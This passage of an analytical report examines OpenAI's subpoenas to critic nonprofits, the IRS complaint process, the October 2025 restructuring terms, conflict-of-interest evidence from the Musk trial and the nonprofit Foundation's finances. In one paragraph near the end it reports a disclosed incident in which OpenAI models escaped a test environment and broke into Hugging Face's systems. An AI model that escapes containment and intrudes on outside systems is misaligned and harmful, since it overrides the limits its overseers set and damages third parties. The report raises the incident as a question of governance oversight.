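By Page's standard, asking The Midas Project about its contacts with Musk was reasonable. Asking for every donor is harder to justify, though OpenAI could argue that a billionaire who wanted to hide his involvement would give through someone else, and that a question about Musk's own gifts would not reveal those donations. The demand for everything about OpenAI's structure is the hardest to defend, because the requests about Musk would already have covered the relevant messages if he had been directing the group. The broader request mostly added the group's dealings with other people.

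Courts have also been wary of this sort of disclosure, and Mowshowitz cites two precedents. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a federal appeals court protected a political campaign's internal messages from disclosure to its opponents in a lawsuit. Under these rulings, donor lists and private messages can still be demanded, but only for a good reason.

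The requests to other groups strengthen the complaint that OpenAI's demands were too broad. OpenAI asked Encode for all documents about SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency and whistleblower protection. Encode supported the bill, which the legislature was still debating. It is hard to see what a nonprofit's work on a transparency bill could have proved about Musk's lawsuit. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill and said it had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. He published the list of requests so that people could judge for themselves, and it confirmed Calvin's description of the SB 53 request. Field reports that OpenAI also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

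In August, a judge also raised doubts, saying the court was reconsidering an earlier decision to let OpenAI pursue discovery about Musk's acquisition efforts and past plans, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. This was a warning about OpenAI's discovery as a whole, not a ruling on The Midas Project's subpoenas. Johnston's lawyers told him that the requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything, and by October he had avoided doing so. Encode also objected, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon wrote that most of OpenAI's questions to Encode were still unanswered when discovery closed.

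### Costs and dissent

The subpoenas burdened groups even if they avoided producing documents. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that small groups would face heavy legal fees whether they answered the subpoenas or fought them, and suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said every insurer he approached for legal cover after the episode turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He called this "another way of constraining speech". The lack of cover was a serious problem for a one-employee group whose work is criticising rich companies, even if OpenAI never intended it.

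Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas. In a post quoted by The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk wanted to harm OpenAI, but thought the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He compared the subpoenas with the exit agreements that had threatened departing staff's equity. OpenAI had corrected those agreements once they became public, but in this case Kwon defended the company's actions.

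None of this shows that OpenAI's leaders set out to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had never seen a company behave this way in 20 years of covering such cases, suggested instead that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. Until October, that seems at least as likely as a deliberate plan. But once Kwon had read the requests and called them routine, the company could no longer blame its lawyers.

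### Whether the IRS complaint provoked the subpoenas

Johnston suspected that OpenAI timed its questions to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the two attorneys general decided whether to allow the restructuring. The questions came 40 days after the IRS complaint, but that timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI was punishing him for going to the IRS.

OpenAI subpoenaed at least six other organisations that had not filed the complaint. The recipients all opposed the restructuring, and for at least some of them the open letter is a more likely trigger than the tax filing. Encode and The Midas Project helped organise the letter, and OpenAI named it in one of its requests to Encode. Johnston also wrote that OpenAI had sent legal demands about the letter. The lawsuit's timetable could also explain when the subpoenas were sent, because OpenAI's lawyers had to collect evidence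 before discovery closed and Musk's case went to trial in 2026. The IRS complaint may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to subpoena the group, but no public evidence singles out the complaint as the reason.

### Who paid for The Midas Project

Kwon was right that the group was newly formed, but that is weak evidence of a connection to Musk. Johnston founded it in early 2024, within months of Musk's first suit, so the dates alone can't rule out a connection, but the group's early conduct makes one unlikely. A front for Musk would presumably have started with OpenAI, and The Midas Project started with Cognition, a much smaller company. Opposition to OpenAI's structure also predates Musk's lawsuit. Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate in January 2024, the month before he sued.

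Johnston told Field that OpenAI could have looked up the group's Form 990 and seen that it brought in less than $75,000 in 2024. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he said. The low total is a good argument against lavish backing by Musk but not a full answer to Kwon, because the public version of a charity's return generally omits donors' names and the 2024 figures don't cover 2025, when the group did most of its work on OpenAI.

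When The Midas Project published *The OpenAI Files* in June 2025, it and the Tech Oversight Project stated that they received no funding, assistance or editorial direction from Musk or any of OpenAI's competitors. This public denial came two months before OpenAI sent the subpoenas, though it was unsworn and OpenAI was free to doubt it. Fortune noted that OpenAI had offered little evidence for its suspicions about its critics' backers.

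One of The Midas Project's donors has a financial interest in a competitor of OpenAI. In 2024 the group received a $31,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him and a few other donors. Tallinn led the first large investment round in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, in 2021. If all of the grant arrived in 2024, it made up more than 40 percent of the group's income that year. Kwon's question about funders with competing commercial interests therefore had some basis, although this connection was through Tallinn and not Musk, whom Kwon had suspected.

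How much this matters depends on why Tallinn gives. He had been funding work on the dangers of advanced AI for years before Anthropic existed, and in 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those dangers. A grant to an AI watchdog fits that history, and $31,000 would be a strangely small sum for an investor trying to damage a company worth $300 billion. The institute is also a distant link to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015. OpenAI named the institute alongside Musk and Meta in its requests to Encode, but Musk's donation to another organisation a decade earlier is almost no evidence of who controlled The Midas Project.

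The argument about funding soon extended to press coverage. OpenAI complained about NBC's October article. Semafor later mentioned the complaint in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, an article about a fellowship that places reporters in newsrooms.

It is reasonable to ask who funds a watchdog, because funding can affect which companies it investigates and which facts it leaves out. Someone worried about Tallinn's grant could check whether The Midas Project treats Anthropic more gently than OpenAI. But the grant is not evidence of whether OpenAI's nonprofit bought API credits from its own subsidiary, or whether a director with a conflict of interest voted on a deal. The answers are in OpenAI's accounts and board minutes.

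## What happened after the restructuring of October 2025

The IRS can demand a charity's accounts and board minutes. If it has demanded those records from OpenAI since The Midas Project complained, federal law bars it from telling anyone, including the group.

### How the IRS handles a complaint

In July 2025, people could report a charity to the IRS by letter or on Form 13909, its complaint form for tax-exempt organisations (IRS, 2023). In February 2026, the IRS added an online tool for tips (IRS, 2026).

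Complainants hear very little after they file. In a 2008 fact sheet, the IRS said it would acknowledge a complaint by letter but could not write again, because section 6103 of the tax code prohibits it from disclosing whether it has begun an examination or what it found. The IRS now says on its website that it doesn't send even that letter, although staff are still supposed to send one under *4.70.6 Classification and Case Assignment (C&CA) Procedures* (2026), the IRS manual for staff who sort complaints. The secrecy frustrates watchdogs, but it prevents a company from learning about a rival's taxes by filing a complaint.

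Under the manual, a triage team closes complaints that don't justify an examination and gives priority to urgent ones, such as those with signs of fraud. Other complaints that look worth examining wait, possibly for a long time, on what the IRS calls a "virtual shelf" until a team of examiners needs more work. If the IRS is already examining the charity, staff pass the complaint to the examiner and close it, so a closed complaint may still be under consideration.

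No public sign of an IRS examination of OpenAI had appeared by early December 2026. The nonprofit reported 501(c)(3) status on its 2024 tax return, filed under its new name, the OpenAI Foundation. *Openai Inc*, a page on the charity-rating website Charity Navigator, still listed it as a 501(c)(3) organisation in July 2026. The page included warnings about a state investigation and several lawsuits, but nothing from the IRS. Neither source comes from the IRS, but the IRS publishes revocations, and the loss of OpenAI's exemption would have been major news.

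Outsiders would notice a revocation, but an examination could go on for years without their knowing. The silence would be the same whether the IRS had dismissed the complaint within a week or had been examining OpenAI for a year, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI was cleared or that an inquiry is under way.

### Control and conflicts under the October 2025 terms

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had signed a memorandum with the company the day before, and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, announced that she would not object either. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, nine months before the IRS complaint, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). There is no evidence that the complaint influenced the terms, though those terms relate to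 nearly all of its allegations.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets. These terms mostly addressed the concern that OpenAI would abandon nonprofit control. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the new structure a significant downgrade from the old one, in which the nonprofit had managed the whole business. Other shareholders can now also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

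The Class N shares are also relevant to whether the excess benefit rules would cover an award of PBC shares to an insider. The nonprofit alone can elect directors, which is a decent argument that it holds a majority of the voting power, but OpenAI's lawyers could respond that the other shareholders can remove those directors.

The Midas Project had also alleged that the mission would no longer come before profit. The attorneys general ruled this out on safety and security issues by requiring the PBC's directors to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, such as lobbying, the directors can balance the mission against those interests. That is weaker than the rule Jill Horwitz and Darryll Jones described, under which the charitable purpose must take priority in any conflict. The scope of "safety and security" is also hard to know, since OpenAI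 has not published its interpretation of the phrase.

The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety and security and can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board. When the restructuring closed, he was the only nonprofit director who didn't, and the agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. These rules offer little protection, because the nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors doesn't mean much if the people who hold it are the same directors.

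The terms on conflicts of interest mostly concern procedure. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominations committees. An independent pay committee would help OpenAI defend an award of shares to Sam Altman. But the PBC's board decides who counts as independent, and the memorandum does not require directors to sell investments or give up other jobs. The business ties that The Midas Project listed could therefore continue.

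The memorandum goes further on API credits, perhaps unintentionally. It requires the PBC to provide the services the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models and APIs, "without compensation". If this covers credits that the nonprofit passes on to others, the nonprofit no longer has a reason to buy them, which largely resolves the concern about charitable money flowing to the company. The concern that free credits win customers for the company remains.

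The memorandum does not mention equity for Altman, so it neither gave him shares nor barred the PBC from giving him some later. Business Today reported that he still held no direct equity in April 2026. If that is correct, he had not by then received the multibillion-dollar gain that The Midas Project had warned about.

### The price of the profit caps

The nonprofit received 26 percent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps.

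Tax law matters here because a charity that gives up a valuable right for too little may be conferring a private benefit on investors. Whether OpenAI's nonprofit got too little depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that under the old structure the nonprofit would have received 2 percent of the first $1 trillion paid out and, once the caps took effect, everything after that. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion under the old structure and would receive $130 billion with a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $4 trillion before and would receive $1.3 trillion now. The two structures would pay the nonprofit the same amount if OpenAI paid out about $1.3 trillion. The real terms were more complicated, and the warrant would improve the new deal at the high end,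 but the nonprofit still made a good trade if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, and possibly a terrible one if AGI makes as much money as OpenAI's founders thought it might.

In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, claim that no independent appraiser confirmed that the price was fair. They add that a court or regulator could therefore demand more shares for the nonprofit. Their claim about the appraisal is at least incomplete, because Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser to analyse the deal. But her announcement doesn't give Moelis's conclusion. Bonta's consent rested on information from OpenAI, including the representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Outsiders can't check the price without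 the terms of the warrant and the old caps, which OpenAI had not fully disclosed.

### Evidence from the Musk trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026 and produced the kind of financial detail that the IRS complaint lacked. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, disclosed a stake in the company worth nearly $30 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by the House Oversight Committee. He also held stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund.

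Brockman's stake may be lawful, even though it looks like exactly what the ban on private inurement should prevent. The IRS would ask what the stake was worth when he received it and whether that was reasonable pay for his work at the time. A later rise in OpenAI's value would not make the pay excessive. Brockman's ties to Altman would matter more if he had a vote on Altman's pay or investments, but he was not on either board in September 2026.

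A court filing also showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that critics of the restructuring published in October 2026. In its 2025 thread, The Midas Project had mentioned possible gains of hundreds of millions of dollars. The new figure is the value of Altman's stakes, not his gains from OpenAI's deals, but it supports the group's view that his outside interests were large enough to need watching.

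One of these deals, a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, fits the complaint's theory better than the examples in the thread. OpenAI signed it about two months after the October agreements, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. OpenAI was the customer, so an inflated price would have moved its money to a company that its insiders partly owned. The *Report Card* calls this "self-dealing", a term that tax law reserves for private foundations. As with the Reddit deal, no public evidence shows that OpenAI overpaid.

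The trial also produced testimony on whether the nonprofit's control was real. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had called that control "illusory", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. This answers Weissman fairly well, though the answer would be stronger if OpenAI had said which models the committee delayed and why.

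Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less helpful to OpenAI's case. He testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may not have meant it as a full description of the nonprofit. Still, the description is odd for a charity whose main remaining power over the company concerns safety.

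Musk lost the case in May. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reported that the company filed confidentially to go public the following month. Musk's defeat removed one threat to the restructuring but did not settle the tax questions, since he never had the authority to enforce tax law. The IRS was not a party to the case and can still reach its own view of the evidence.

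### Congress and the states

On 8 May 2026, during the trial, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest. He wanted to know whether executives were using money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies they had invested in. His main example was the fusion company Helion. According to press reports he cited, Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value.

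The Helion allegation comes closer to a usable tax allegation than most of the IRS complaint, because it identifies a deal, a price and an insider who would have gained. If Helion had been worth half the proposed valuation, OpenAI would have overpaid by about $250 million, and the deal would have inflated the value of Altman's own stake, which the *Report Card* puts at about $1.7 billion. If Altman had suggested the deal, recusing himself from the final vote would not have fully solved the problem. But the letter describes a proposal, which would not create an excess benefit unless OpenAI carried it out. Comer set a deadline of 22 May for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict policies since 2015, including records of the audit committee that reviews directors' conflicts.

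Ten Republican state attorneys general then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock market listings, to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI went public. EyesOnOpenAI sent the SEC its own letter, asking it to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI had disclosed the risks in its governance. The SEC has no authority over a charity's tax exemption. But companies that go public must normally disclose significant deals with their directors and executives, so OpenAI's prospectus could contain answers to some of The Midas Project's questions.

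Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that California Attorney General Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in response to a public records request. They did not say what the investigation covered.

These inquiries resemble the IRS complaint, but the complaint may not have prompted them. Comer cited press investigations and disclosures from the trial, and reporters had been writing about Altman's investments since at least 2024. The Midas Project's research had some influence on OpenAI's other critics. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) referred readers to *The OpenAI Files* for evidence of directors' business ties.

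### The Foundation's money

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, which made it the largest American charity by estimated assets. These figures come from its latest tax filing, which the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. About $140.2 billion of the total was equity in the PBC, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares.

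As a result, the nonprofit's tax exemption has become far more valuable. Without it, the nonprofit would owe about $29 billion at the 21 percent corporate rate if it sold all its equity at that price, assuming it had paid almost nothing for that equity.

The nonprofit's spending grew more slowly. It awarded about $41 million to over 200 organisations in 2025. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and by December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. A billion dollars is about 0.6 percent of the nonprofit's assets. A private foundation of its size would have to pay out roughly 5 percent a year, or more than $8 billion, but this rule does not apply to public charities. Most of the nonprofit's wealth was also in shares of a company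 that was not yet publicly traded, which made it harder to spend.

The reported totals don't separate cash from API credits, so they can't settle the complaint's allegation about grants. Not For Private Gain found a newer version of the same problem. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to be contributing from their commercial arms. If the Foundation paid a bill the PBC would otherwise have paid, the PBC's investors gained at the charity's expense. One partnership in a plainly charitable project is unlikely to endanger an exemption, but repeated payments of this kind might be a private benefit problem.

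### Compliance after a year

Staff at Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two of the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed, wrote Not For Private Gain's September report. Their review was careful, though they were hardly neutral. Of the 20 commitments they checked, they rated 13 as compliant or presumably compliant and none as clearly broken. They rated three as "potentially noncompliant": the duty to put the mission first on safety, the commitment to provide the nonprofit with staff and resources, and the independence of the PBC's directors.

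Their doubts about independence repeat part of the IRS complaint. They counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The Midas Project had named four of them, Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi. The other two, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 and ran companies that were OpenAI customers. As with Sierra and Quora, buying OpenAI's products is weak evidence of an improper benefit. It is surprising, though, that OpenAI chose two more directors from its customers after a year of criticism on this point. OpenAI had also not disclosed the details of its conflict policy or confirmed who sat on the PBC's independent committees.

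The doubts about safety came from an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain asked whether anyone had told Kolter's committee about the warning signs in the preceding weeks. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation, but this doesn't show what the committee knew beforehand. The nonprofit had no publicly known staff of its own to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors.

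On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit's. This met the requirement for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The California memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but the *Report Card* accepts that Christiano counts. It grades OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

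That criticism is fair about the numbers but a little ungenerous about the appointment. OpenAI could have met the requirement by taking an existing director off the PBC's board, and instead chose someone with a long record of worrying about the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano can object, ask for documents and vote against his colleagues, but he and Kolter can't outvote the other nine.
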